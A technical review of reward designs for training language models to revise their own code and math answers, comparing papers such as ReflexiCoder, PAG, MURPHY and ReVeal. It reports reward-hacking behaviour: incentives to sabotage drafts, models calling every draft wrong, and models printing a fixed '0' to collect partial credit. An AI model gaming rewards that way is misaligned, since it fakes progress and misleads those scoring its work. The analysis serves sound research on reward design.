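Most of the harm from revision can come from models finding faults that aren't there. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about materials science, five models without extended reasoning reviewed their own answers and made 342 worse and 233 better. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found a nonexistent fault. Without those roughly 238 cases, revision would have produced a net gain of about 129 correct answers instead of a net loss of 109. The models also missed real errors. In 56.1% of the cases where a wrong answer stayed wrong, they had repeated it.

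The net loss was 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, in line with the break-even condition.

### Charging for a standstill

One way to keep a model from leaving every answer alone is to penalize it for leaving a wrong answer unchanged. In *ReflexiCoder*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026) included such a penalty in a reward for code. They trained Qwen3-8B to write a program, reflect on it and write a revised program, with at most five programs per problem. Tests scored every program during training, but the model never received the results.

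The model labels each reflection with a verdict. If it finds a bug, it fixes the program and reflects again. If it judges the program correct, it writes one cleaner or faster version and stops. Because even a correct draft gets rewritten, leaving an answer alone here means preserving what the program does.

Each revision earns an improvement signal that depends on Δ, the change in the share of tests passed.

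| What happens to the share of tests passed | Improvement signal |
|---|---|
| Rises | tanh(Δ/0.1) |
| Stays at 100% | 0.05 |
| Falls | −tanh(\|Δ\|/0.1) |
| Stays the same, below 100% | −1 |

The tanh function climbs from 0 and levels off near 1, so a rise of 10 percentage points earns 0.76 and a rise of 30 points earns almost 1. Later revisions weigh more, each about 22% more than the one before, and the weights in an episode add up to 1. If M is the weighted sum of the signals, the quality part of the reward is

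Q = [1 if the final program passes every test] + 0.5M.

An efficiency term favours large gains in few revisions. For n revisions, with the share of tests passed going from r₀ in the draft to rₙ at the end, it is

E = [1/n if the final program passes every test] + (rₙ − r₀)/max(1, n − 1).

A response in the required format earns 0.5Q + E + 1, and any other response earns 0. Another factor reduces the reward if the model makes more than five revisions, but a model that keeps to five programs makes at most four revisions, so the reduction doesn't apply.

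The table applies these formulas to episodes with one revision.

| Tests passed, draft to revision | Improvement signal | Efficiency term | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.75 |
| 70% to 100% | 1.00 | 1.30 | 3.05 |
| 100% to 100% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 2.51 |
| 70% to 65% | −0.46 | −0.05 | 0.83 |
| 70% to 70% | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 100% to 0% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.25 |

Under the formula used by Jiang, Shen and colleagues, a program that fails every test and is then fixed earns 1.24 more than one that was right from the start. This contradicts their statement that a correct draft followed by one short improvement earns the most. The efficiency term, which counts the gain over the draft a second time, accounts for 1.00 of the difference. Because the whole episode shares one reward, the model has the familiar incentive to weaken its draft.

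The incentive depends on how reliably the model can fix its mistakes. If the model never spoils a correct draft, a draft that fails every test earns more on average only when the model repairs such drafts more than about 59% of the time. Without test results to guide it, a model may rarely do that well on its real mistakes, but it could do better on a bug it planted itself.

For programs that pass either every test or none, a repair earns 3.00 more than leaving the program wrong, and a regression earns 2.76 less than keeping it right. This gives a λ of about 0.92, so the reward favours editing slightly more than a pass-fail score for the revision does. The bonus for keeping a perfect score has almost no influence because, after weighting, it adds only 0.0125 to the total, while the standstill penalty subtracts 0.25.

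The standstill penalty can also favor a small regression over no change. A revision that breaks one test in 20 earns 0.83, but one that leaves an imperfect score unchanged earns 0.75. Any net loss of less than about 8% of the tests earns more than no change. A model that can't find the bug therefore does better to change something and risk a small regression than to leave the program as it is.

### What ReflexiCoder learned

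Jiang, Shen and colleagues retrained the model with parts of the reward removed. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Version | HumanEval | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 89.02% | 32.63% | 37.75% | 23.70% |
| Full reward | 94.51% | 35.00% | 52.21% | 37.34% |
| Without the improvement signal | 93.29% | 34.74% | 39.19% | 34.10% |
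| Without the efficiency term | 91.46% | 33.42% | 42.41% | 29.92% |

Removing the improvement signal lowered scores by 13 points on LiveCodeBench, but by only about 3 on Codeforces and less than 2 on the other two benchmarks. LiveCodeBench and Codeforces both consist of competitive programming problems, so it is hard to explain why the drops differ so much, and each version has only one reported result. The experiment removes all four cases of the signal together, so it can't separate the effect of the standstill charge or the hold bonus from that of the reward for gains.

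These scores are for single programs, written without the prompt that asks for reflection. They are evidence that the reward made the model a better programmer, but they don't measure whether it revises well. With the reflection prompt, the model solved 54.12% of LiveCodeBench and 36.84% of BigCodeBench, gains of a little under two points each. Some of that gain may come from the prompt rather than the revision. Jiang, Shen and colleagues don't report a right-to-wrong rate or the accuracy of the drafts written under that prompt, which would show whether the model was writing deliberately weak drafts.

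The trained model made exactly one revision on all 164 HumanEval problems and on 1,139 of 1,140 BigCodeBench problems. It stopped so soon because extra revisions lower the reward. Going from passing no tests to passing all of them in one revision earns 3.75, while doing it in two, with half passing after the first, earns 3.25. Rewriting an already correct program a second time lowers the reward from 2.51 to 2.01.

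Jiang, Shen and colleagues describe this pattern as disciplined, but it is weak evidence of good judgement. Their prompt lets a model stop after one revision only if it has judged the draft free of bugs, yet about 720 of the final BigCodeBench programs were wrong. If the model followed the prompt in those cases, it had either approved a faulty draft or broken a correct one while tidying it. Otherwise, it skipped the second review. A model that could recognise its errors would presumably have revised the failing programs more often than the others.

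The model could revise its answer more than once on some problems. In a published example, it noticed in its first reflection that a program accepted equal neighbouring values where the problem required a strict increase. It corrected the comparison, then reflected again and made the program faster.

The quality part of the reward became persistently negative during training for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but stayed positive for models with at least 4 billion parameters. Jiang, Shen and colleagues suspect that the smallest model made unstable or harmful revisions. But under their formula, a wrong program that never changes also scores −0.5, so the small model may just have failed to repair anything.

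### Comparing with answers that had no refinement

In PASR (proactive self-refinement), a method from Han and colleagues, the model revises its reasoning in specially marked passages while still writing it, then gives one answer, so there is no complete draft to score. To estimate whether the refinement helped, Han and colleagues instead compare the answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same question sampled without refinement.

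A refined answer earns +1 if it scores clearly above this average, −1 if it scores clearly below, and −0.5 if the difference is within a small tolerance. The total reward is the sum of this value, the answer's own score (between 0 and 1), and +1 or −1 for the format. Another language model scores the answers against a reference. On 50 cases that two people also checked, it agreed with them 91% of the time.

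Using separate answers for comparison removes the direct benefit of a weak start. If the model reasons badly at first and then recovers, the average it has to beat stays the same, so it gains nothing from the bad reasoning and risks failing to recover.

The drawback is that the comparison no longer measures the refinement's effect. Suppose ordinary answers to a question are right half the time. A response that was on the right track throughout still beats the average and earns +1, even if its refinement was useless. A response that spoils a correct line of reasoning earns −1, the same as one that was wrong from beginning to end. On questions like this, the extra term only widens the gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 3.

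On a question that ordinary answers always get right, even a correct refined answer earns −0.5. Han and colleagues intend this as a penalty for needless refinement, but their formula also applies it to responses that contain no refinement. If every correct response to an easy question receives the same penalty, GRPO subtracts it out and the model learns nothing from it. The penalty discourages needless refinement only if responses without refinement are exempt.

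Averaging several comparison answers makes the reward less dependent on luck. With only one comparison answer, a right response to the half-solved question would earn +1 if that answer was wrong and −0.5 if it was right. When Han and colleagues used a single comparison answer with Qwen2.5-7B, the model's average over ten benchmarks fell from 61.7 to 57.2. Rewarding every refinement, useful or not, lowered it to 56.2.

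| Model | Before training | With PASR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.9 | 61.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.9 | 69.1 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.8 | 71.7 | 4.9 |

The paper's text reports the first gain as 4.8 points, but the averages in its table differ by 5.8. Half of that gain comes from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, where the score rose from 46 to 75. The same model's score on Winogrande, a commonsense reasoning test, fell from 64.7 to 57.0. Qwen3-8B's responses also became 41.6% shorter on average.

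There is little evidence on how often revision makes right answers wrong. In a sample of 384 questions, the original model got 267 wrong, and PASR got 235 of those right, or 88%. For the 117 that the original model got right, Han and colleagues say only that many answers stayed nearly unchanged, without reporting how many became wrong.

A calculation shows why the missing number matters. If PASR had repaired 88% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers across the ten benchmarks, the model would have had to lose about 43% of its right ones to end at 69.1. More likely, the sample isn't typical of the benchmarks. The 88% also comes from comparing separate answers from two models, so it may include questions the original model would have solved on another try.

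Most of the 2,678 PASR refinements from training brought the response back to the task or added missing information, and fewer corrected errors. Han and colleagues attribute this to the training questions, which were mainly general instructions. They traced the 32 answers that remained wrong in their sample to gaps in the model's knowledge and to its failure to detect or locate its own errors.

### Checking the answer first

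Developers can reward a model directly for judging its drafts, rather than hoping it learns to do so as a by-product. In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a draft, check it step by step and end the check with a verdict on whether the draft is correct. The model writes a second attempt only if it finds the draft wrong. Otherwise, the episode ends.

Each attempt earns 1 if it is right, and each check earns 1 if its verdict is accurate. The second attempt also earns a change reward like SCoRe's, with α = 1. As in SCoRe, every turn gets credit only for its own reward.

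After training, the models judged their own drafts far better on 500 mathematics problems. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues don't report how often the models spoiled right drafts or repaired wrong ones, but their other figures put limits on both rates. A model that revises only the drafts it flags can't spoil more right drafts than it flags. That limit and the change in accuracy together give a range for the repair rate.

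| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts right | 62.2% | 80.3% |
| Final answers right | 65.2% | 82.3% |
| Right drafts flagged as wrong | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Wrong drafts flagged as wrong | 65.8% | 76.4% |
| Implied regression rate q | 0–8.8% | 0–5.8% |
| Implied repair rate p | 8–22% | 10–34% |

The smaller model flagged about 30% of its drafts for a second attempt, and roughly four in five of those were wrong. It fixed at most about a third of the wrong drafts it flagged, while the larger model fixed at most 44%. After training, the main obstacle for these models had shifted from finding errors to correcting them.

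PAG's overall advantage over always revising was modest. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, PAG reached 65.2% after revision, compared with 63.9% for Jiang, Xiong and colleagues' own version of SCoRe. Ordinary two-turn training reached 64.0%, or 64.5% with a third attempt added to make up for PAG's extra checking step.

Once the model checked first, the change reward added little. Final accuracy was 64.7% without the reward, 64.4% with it alone, and 65.2% when the advantages of attempts and checks were also normalised separately. Raising α to 5 or 10 brought no improvement.

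When Jiang, Xiong and colleagues made the model write a second attempt after every check, even if it had judged the first correct, it soon stopped changing its answers. Kumar and colleagues saw the same behaviour collapse in ordinary two-turn training. Training gives a model less incentive to copy its drafts if it revises only those it judges to be wrong.

The effect of checking may also last after the check is removed. When the researchers removed the check and allowed the trained model up to eight attempts, including the draft, its accuracy approached that of the full method as the number of attempts grew. Without the check, the model revised right and wrong answers alike, so it must have kept most of the right ones or recovered them later.

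### Three ways to spoil the check

The check stays reliable only if its reward depends solely on whether the verdict is accurate. In one experiment, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues let rewards from later turns count towards earlier ones, and the model learned to call every draft wrong. If the second attempt's reward passes back in full, the model loses no reward by calling a correct draft wrong, as long as it then repeats the correct answer. The check earns 0 instead of 1, but the second attempt adds 1.

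Rewarding only the last output of the episode had the opposite result, and the model stopped revising and approved every draft. Approving a correct draft secures the reward immediately, whereas revising it risks losing the reward. Approval is therefore the safer choice for a model that can't reliably spot its errors and rarely fixes them. Draft accuracy on the training problems still kept rising.

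In a third version, the draft earned no reward of its own. The model then earned the reward for an accurate check by writing arbitrary drafts and correctly flagging them as wrong. Its second attempts still improved, so final accuracy rose normally and would not have exposed the problem.

### How the model checks

An accurate check can still let through too many errors or raise too many false alarms. *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for a model to check its mathematics answers. It can solve the problem again and compare the results, or it can test the answer another way. For instance, one model using the second method had to find a vector whose cross product with a given vector was known. A cross product is perpendicular to both vectors, so the model checked whether its answer was perpendicular to the known product, rejected its first answer and found one that passed.

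When Qwen2.5-Math-7B checked answers by solving the problem again, it recognised 91.2% of right answers but only 56.7% of wrong ones. With the other kind of check, it recognised 82.8% of right answers and 68.0% of wrong ones. Two other models showed the same trade-off. Ma and colleagues suggest that a model solving the problem again tends to follow its earlier solution and repeat the mistake. They chose the other kind of check for training because its verdicts were less biased towards approval.

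The better choice depends on how often the drafts are right. If 800 of 1,000 drafts are right, solving again would flag about 113 wrong drafts and 70 right ones, while the alternative would flag about 136 wrong and 138 right. The alternative finds 23 more errors but raises 68 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if the model seldom spoils a right draft when revising it.

Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on sequences of one to four attempts, each with a check. In each sequence, only the last attempt was right. Some sequences had only one attempt, so the models also saw correct first attempts that needed no revision. They then compared two rewards of +1 or −1, one given only for the last answer and the other for every attempt and every check.

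For the second reward, Ma and colleagues compared attempts that had the same history of successes and failures, such as one wrong attempt followed by an accurate check. A repair is therefore measured against the average for other repairs, which easy first drafts don't raise.

Across seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 59.3% after fine-tuning, 62.4% with the reward for the last answer and 62.0% with the reward for every step. The reward for every step improved the overall accuracy of the checks more, while the reward for the last answer made the model better at catching wrong answers and its approvals more reliable.

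Ma and colleagues found that both rewards raised the share of wrong first answers that ended up right and lowered the share of right first answers that ended up wrong, though they present the rates only in a graph. Neither reward had a separate penalty for making a right answer wrong. After the fine-tuning, scoring only the last answer was enough to improve both rates, perhaps because the model could already choose to stop.

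## Whether a regression matters when it can be undone

Penalizing regressions is based on the assumption that a bad revision replaces a good answer. If a system keeps every version and a reliable checker picks the best, a bad revision wastes only the time spent on it. A penalty could even do harm by discouraging risky edits. In an earlier example, a per-test penalty discouraged an edit that had a 30% chance of completing a program and a 70% chance of breaking two tests. But if the model can return to the original program after each failure, four independent tries give it a 76% chance of a fully correct program.

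The advantage grows over many rounds. With a repair rate p of 0.3 and a regression rate q of 0.05, a model that gets 95% of its drafts right and revises everything falls to about 87% after five rounds. If a perfect checker restores every right answer that a revision spoils, accuracy after n rounds is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − p)ⁿ,

which is about 99% after five. The regression rate no longer appears in the formula. This assumes that p stays constant, although the problems that survive several rounds are probably harder to fix.

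### Last, best and every version

Suppose a model writes four successive versions of a program, which pass 70%, 40%, 100% and 80% of the tests. A reward could count only the last version, only the best one, or all of them. The table compares this episode with a steadier one and with one in which the model never changes its draft.

| Scores of the four versions | Last | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
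| 0.7, 0.4, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.725 |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.825 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The first episode gets the highest reward only if the reward uses the best version's score. Its drop to 0.4 lowers the average score but not the last one, because the model later recovers. Its drop from 1.0 to 0.8 lowers both.

The last version is the right one to score when an assistant revises its answer and the user relies on the final reply. Rewarding each change in score, with equal weights and no discounting, is also a way of scoring the last version, because the rewards add up to the last score minus the first. The best version is the right one to score in a search with a trusted checker, such as one for a fast program that anyone can time. If each version goes live as soon as the model writes it, every version matters, and a plain average of the scores is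 fair only if each version stays live equally long.

With pass-fail scores and one revision, the best-version return averages a + (1 − a)p, the same as for training that stops at the first right answer. Both have the same weakness, which is that a higher regression rate q doesn't lower the return.

### The argument from one-step recoverability

Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, argue that training can reward each turn separately because it is possible to go from any attempt to a correct program in one turn. Whether a program is correct depends only on the problem, not on earlier programs, so an ideal model could ignore a broken version and write a correct one next.

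They call such a task one-step recoverable. Let R(x, y) be 1 if program y solves problem x and 0 otherwise. For an ideal model, the advantage of writing y is

A\*(s, y) = R(x, y) − max R(x, y′),

where the maximum is over all possible programs. The state s, which contains the earlier attempts, doesn't affect the right-hand side. The definition given by Jain and colleagues requires only that A\* be at most 1, which is true of any task because no choice can beat the best one. *COBALT* states the more useful bound, −1 ≤ A\* ≤ 0. A bad program costs at most one turn's reward and does no damage to later turns.

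Being able to undo mistakes limits how fast their effects add up. If a model has a 1% chance of a mistake in each of ten turns, and each mistake ruins only that turn, it loses 0.1 turns on average. If each mistake instead ruined that turn and every later one, the average loss would be close to 0.55 turns. The loss grows in proportion to the number of turns in the first case and up to the square of that number in the second.

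Jain and colleagues based a training method called μCode on this argument. The model writes programs over up to three turns, with feedback from public tests. A second model, the verifier, learns to rank programs by how likely they are to be correct. For each problem, the verifier picks the best program from all the attempts collected. The first model then learns to write that program from every recorded state, using imitation instead of reinforcement learning.

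The table shows the share of problems solved with one program per turn. Multi-STaR is a comparison method that trains a model to imitate whole episodes ending in a correct program.

| Training | Llama 1B, MBPP | Llama 1B, HumanEval | Llama 8B, MBPP | Llama 8B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 29.3% | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| Multi-STaR | 36.7% | 33.5% | 57.7% | 59.8% |
| μCode | 37.9% | 35.4% | 62.3% | 57.9% |

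μCode came first in two of the four comparisons and last in one. When the models wrote five programs per turn and chose among them with the public tests and a verifier, μCode led in three, though by only 0.2 points in one of those.

These scores don't test whether real models can recover in one turn. That assumption describes an ideal model, which would also get its first draft right. Real agents recover much less reliably, and in Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests, most tests that failed never passed later. A real model's chance of recovering also depends on its history, since a nearly correct draft is easier to fix than a badly wrong one.

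*COBALT* narrows this gap by choosing its training data. It collects episodes from a fixed model and discards those in which no program was correct. It then cuts the rest into partial episodes and trains a model to write only the next program, with that program's hidden-test pass rate as the main reward. The benefit depended on how often the original episodes contained a correct program. On problems where 25% to 50% of them did, training raised accuracy from 30.1% to 57.4%. Where fewer than 25% did, accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 7.9%. *COBALT* notes that one more turn may not be enough to recover from some states, such as misleading feedback or a fundamental misunderstanding of the problem.

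### Paying early versions for later success

If some versions are easier to repair than others, an early version's value depends partly on the versions that follow it. Baronio and colleagues compared several ways to account for this when training Kevin, their model for writing GPU kernels. The table applies their rules to the sequence 0.7, 0.4, 1.0, 0.8.

| Credit for each version | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
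|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Best score in the episode | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Discounted sum of its own and later scores, γ = 0.4 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.32 | 0.80 |
| Discounted maximum of its own and later scores, γ = 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Giving every version the best score in the episode rewards the second version, a regression, as much as the third. Baronio and colleagues found that training this way was inefficient because it ignored what each turn had contributed. The discounted maximum gives the second version more credit than the first because the second is one turn closer to the best version. The discounted sum reduces the second version's credit because its own score is low.

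Baronio and colleagues judged each episode by its fastest correct kernel, so a late regression could not lower the result. Yet over eight turns, the model trained with the discounted sum (γ = 0.4) improved the most, despite weaker first attempts. With fewer turns, the discounted maximum (γ = 0.8) did better. The sum may work better over long episodes because it counts every later version and so gives the model something to learn from in each turn, whereas a maximum ignores all but one score. The paper presents this comparison only as a graph.

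Kevin's advantage over a model trained on single attempts appeared only when the models revised their kernels. When each model wrote 128 kernels per task as separate attempts, Kevin's fastest kernels averaged 0.65 times the baseline speed and the other model's averaged 0.70. When they wrote the same number in 16 episodes of eight turns, Kevin reached 1.10 and the other model 0.85. Both found a correct kernel for 82% of tasks.

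*MURPHY* (2026) applies the best-version idea to a tree of revisions. The model writes eight programs for a problem, then eight revisions of each program that fails any test. Under the maximum rule, a program's credit is the higher of its own pass rate and the best credit among its revisions. Credit can therefore never fall because a revision went badly. The alternative, the mean rule, gives a failed program

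(r + γ · average credit of its revisions) / (remaining turns + 1),

where r is its own pass rate. Suppose a draft scores 0.7 and has three revisions that score 0.4, 1.0 and 0.8. With one turn remaining and γ = 1, the draft gets 1.0 under the maximum rule and about 0.72 under the mean rule. If all three revisions had scored 0.4, it would get 0.7 and 0.55.

Both rules still penalize revisions that regress. *MURPHY* compares each revision with the others of the same draft, so one that scores 0.4 has a negative advantage if the others score 0.8 and 1.0. The maximum rule is lenient only toward the draft. If each revision has a 30% chance of success, at least one of eight succeeds 94% of the time, and a wrong draft then gets the same credit as a right one. In ordinary use, the model would write only one revision and succeed 30% of the time.

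The next table gives the share of problems solved with up to three attempts. The GRPO models trained on single attempts, with the same number of programs per problem.

| Model | Training | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | 82.1% | 57.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mean rule, γ = 1 | 85.6% | 60.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Maximum rule | 86.6% | 62.0% | 20.3% |
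| OLMo-2-7B | GRPO | 43.7% | 35.8% | 2.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Mean rule, γ = 1 | 41.9% | 34.4% | 1.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Maximum rule | 52.2% | 39.7% | 3.4% |

For Qwen, the two rules differ by at most about a point, which is within the variation between runs. For OLMo, the maximum rule scores much higher on HumanEval. *MURPHY* attributes this advantage to rare successes, which an average dilutes. But both training and testing stop once a program passes the tests in use, so these results give little evidence of what further revision does to correct programs.

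### Paying each revision for its own change

*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different scheme, which credits earlier turns for later success only through the final score. The model writes a program, writes its own tests, runs them and then revises. Every turn receives the same shared reward of 5 times the final program's pass rate, plus 1 for the correct format. The first program also earns its own pass rate, and each revision earns the change in pass rate.

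For programs scoring 0.7, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.8 in sequence, the shared reward is 5. Each program also earns a reward equal to the change in score, starting from zero, which gives 0.7, −0.3, 0.6 and −0.2. The change reward for a revision also goes to the tests written just before it, because bad tests can cause a bad revision. Those tests earn a separate reward equal to the fraction of them that a known correct solution passes. The first program gets no credit for the size of a later improvement, which removes the direct incentive to write a weak draft.

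Jin and colleagues compared this scheme with the shared reward alone. The last two columns give the share of wrong programs that were repaired and the share of correct programs that were broken.

| Base model and problems | Reward | Solved | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, LiveCodeBench | Shared only | 36.1% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, LiveCodeBench | With turn rewards | 37.7% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
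| DAPO-Qwen-32B, CodeContests | Shared only | 27.4% | 9.2% | 2.4% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, CodeContests | With turn rewards | 30.4% | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench | Shared only | 37.1% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench | With turn rewards | 38.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

The turn rewards seem to have eliminated regressions with the first base model, while the second had none to eliminate. The regression rates of zero also don't quite fit the other figures. On LiveCodeBench, the first model solved 34.8% of problems in its first turn. Repairing 5.6% of the rest without breaking anything would have added 3.7 points, but accuracy rose by only 2.9. On CodeContests, accuracy should have risen by 9.6 points but rose by 8.1. Some regressions may be missing from the count, or the rates may come from a different set of runs.

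The turn rewards cover both programs and tests, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the change reward from that of the reward for valid tests. When Jin and colleagues added only the change reward, the model solved 38.0% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 37.7% under the full scheme, and 28.2% of CodeContests problems, compared with 30.4%. They don't report how many correct programs the model broke when trained with only the change reward added.

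### Choosing a version with an imperfect checker

Poor tests can cause regressions as well as fail to catch them. During training, Jin and colleagues discard any test that the known solution fails. In use there is no known solution, so the model has to rely on its own tests, about 88% of which were valid late in training. When Jin and colleagues paired the trained program writer with an untrained test writer, the program writer broke 1.3% of its correct programs, compared with the reported zero when the trained model wrote both programs and tests.

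Keeping the old version still helps if the checker makes mistakes, but less. Suppose a system keeps the draft and one revision, and when exactly one of them is right, the checker picks the wrong one with probability e. Revision then raises accuracy only if

q < [p(1 − a)/a] · [(1 − e)/e].

The first factor is the earlier break-even limit without a checker. When 90% of drafts are right and p = 0.3, that limit is 0.033. A checker that chooses wrongly 10% of the time raises it to 0.3, and one that chooses at random leaves it at 0.033.

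In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) tested a language-model judge on 80 runs of an airline customer-service agent. It approved 10% of the failed runs and rejected 21% of the successful ones. If these errors were independent and a coin toss settled ties, the judge would pick a bad run over a good one about 15% of the time, and the tolerable regression rate would be more than five times as high as without the judge. But all four false approvals came from a single task, so the errors weren't independent, and on some tasks such a judge may prefer the bad run every time.

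A system that keeps every version also can't recover the best one if its tests don't distinguish that version from the others. Jain and colleagues had their 8-billion-parameter model write five programs per turn and compared ways to choose among them. On MBPP, choosing by public tests gave 68.7% accuracy on the full set of tests, compared with 60.5% for choosing at random. On HumanEval, both methods gave 59.1%.

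Faulty tests can score a worse version above a better one. In one experiment, *COBALT* swaps the expected outputs of two public tests, so that a correct program fails both. Over eight turns, the accuracy of its trained Qwen3-8B model fell from 47.0% to 41.4% as the model changed correct programs to satisfy the feedback. Saving the earlier programs would not help if the same tests were used to choose among them. When examples with faulty feedback were added to the training data, accuracy instead rose by 2.8 points over the eight turns.

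### What restoring an old version can't undo

Restoring an old version of a self-contained program means reading a saved file, which is more reliable than asking a model to recreate that version. Wang and Qi changed their airline agent's instructions and then undid the changes in both ways. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original behaviour to within normal variation between runs. When a model had to write the reversal itself, the agent's results still differed from the original on 16% of tasks beyond that variation.

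Restoring the old instructions, even perfectly, doesn't change what customers experienced while the changed ones were in use. The changed instructions altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, some for better and some for worse. If every version goes live, a reward based only on the last or best version doesn't count the harm done by the others.

Agents also change things outside their own code. *Planarian* (2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring an agent's work, says a restoration must cover local files, remote services and the agent's context together. Otherwise, the agent may act on a memory of changes that no longer exist. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, distinguishes reverting a stored fact from undoing an outside effect such as a payment or a deletion. It found that rollback was the least developed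 capability.

The damage may also not be visible at first. *SetupX* (2026), which describes agents that prepare the software a project needs to run, notes that a repair can seem to work but cause a conflict several steps later. Its agent saves snapshots and can return to any of them, but going back also removes the useful work done since. If an agent breaks a feature at the third request in a series and discovers this at the tenth, restoring the code from before the third request discards seven requests' work along with the mistake.

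Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, address this trade-off for agents on long tasks. Their system saves the state before each action. When a reviewing model judges that the current path has failed, the system restores the latest saved state that doesn't contain the cause of the failure. It keeps notes on what the agent learned so that the agent doesn't repeat the mistake. This raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points without further training of the agent. The method still depends on the reviewer's judgement, since going back too early cuts off a path that might have worked, and going back too late lets more work build on the mistake.

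## How rewards for revision are gamed

A model can earn more reward for a revision without improving the answer. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that meets an objective as written but misses what its designer wanted. They collected about 60 examples. Because of the reward formula alone, a model can gain reward by writing a weak draft on purpose or by breaking tests and fixing them again. Other kinds of gaming depend on flaws in the tests, the feedback or the judge.

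### Rewards along the way

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, but the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more on average than human players without having to finish the race.

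Intermediate rewards can keep an agent from finding a strategy that would earn more. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to stack one Lego brick on another with a simulated robot arm. The agent learned nothing when it was rewarded only for a finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. To the reward of 1 for stacking, they added 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for lifting it. The agent then learned to grasp the brick but got no further. It learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the brick approached its place on the stack.

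In one failed version, the agent held on to the brick because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Stacking would have earned more reward in the long run, since a stacked brick earns four times as much as a held one. A model that loses reward for every broken test faces a similar temporary loss when a useful rewrite briefly breaks something. In another failed version, the agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the reward measured the brick's position at the wrong point.

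Popov and colleagues also found they could drop the intermediate rewards if they started episodes at points along a successful run, often close to the goal. The reward for the finished stack was then enough for training to work.

### When two rewards disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether gaming is possible. Let J₁ be a policy's average return under the true reward and J₂ its average return under the reward used in training. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

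J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π then raises the training reward and lowers the true one.

Their example is a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. A reward that counts only two of the rooms is safe because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic can be gamed because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. The same reasoning applies to a program with three equally valuable features. If the tests cover two of them, a revision that gains a tested feature can lose at most one untested feature, which leaves the program no worse. If the tests cover only one, a revision can earn reward by gaining that feature while losing the other two.

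The result is much stricter for policies that choose their outputs with some randomness, as language models do. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every random policy is allowed, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. For example, suppose one model always writes programs that pass nine tests out of ten, while another writes programs that pass all ten 40% of the time and none otherwise. The first model has the higher average pass rate (0.9 versus 0.4), but the second has the higher average pass-fail score (0.4 versus 0). This happens even though the pass-fail score never reverses the order of any two individual programs' pass rates.

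This definition covers any change of policy that could do harm, even one that training is unlikely to find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition, in which a policy counts as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation.

### Credit for programs that merely run

*Agnostics* directly tests a small partial reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to write programs in Lua, a language with far less public code than Python. Their usual reward was pass-fail, but in two further runs they gave 0.2 to programs that finished without an error and produced wrong output. The table counts only fully correct programs.

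| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems | Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| With 0.2 for wrong output, first run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| With 0.2 for wrong output, second run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

During training, reward from partial credit rose faster than reward from full credit. The models often labeled an answer a "draft" and then wrote a program that printed a fixed string such as "0" regardless of the problem.

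A little arithmetic shows why this paid. A program that prints a fixed string earns 0.2 almost every time. Suppose a real attempt solves the problem with probability s, and crashes or runs out of time with probability k. Its average reward is

s + 0.2(1 − s − k),

which is more than 0.2 only if s is greater than k/4. A model that solves 10% of problems and crashes on half of them averages 0.18, so it would earn more by printing a zero.

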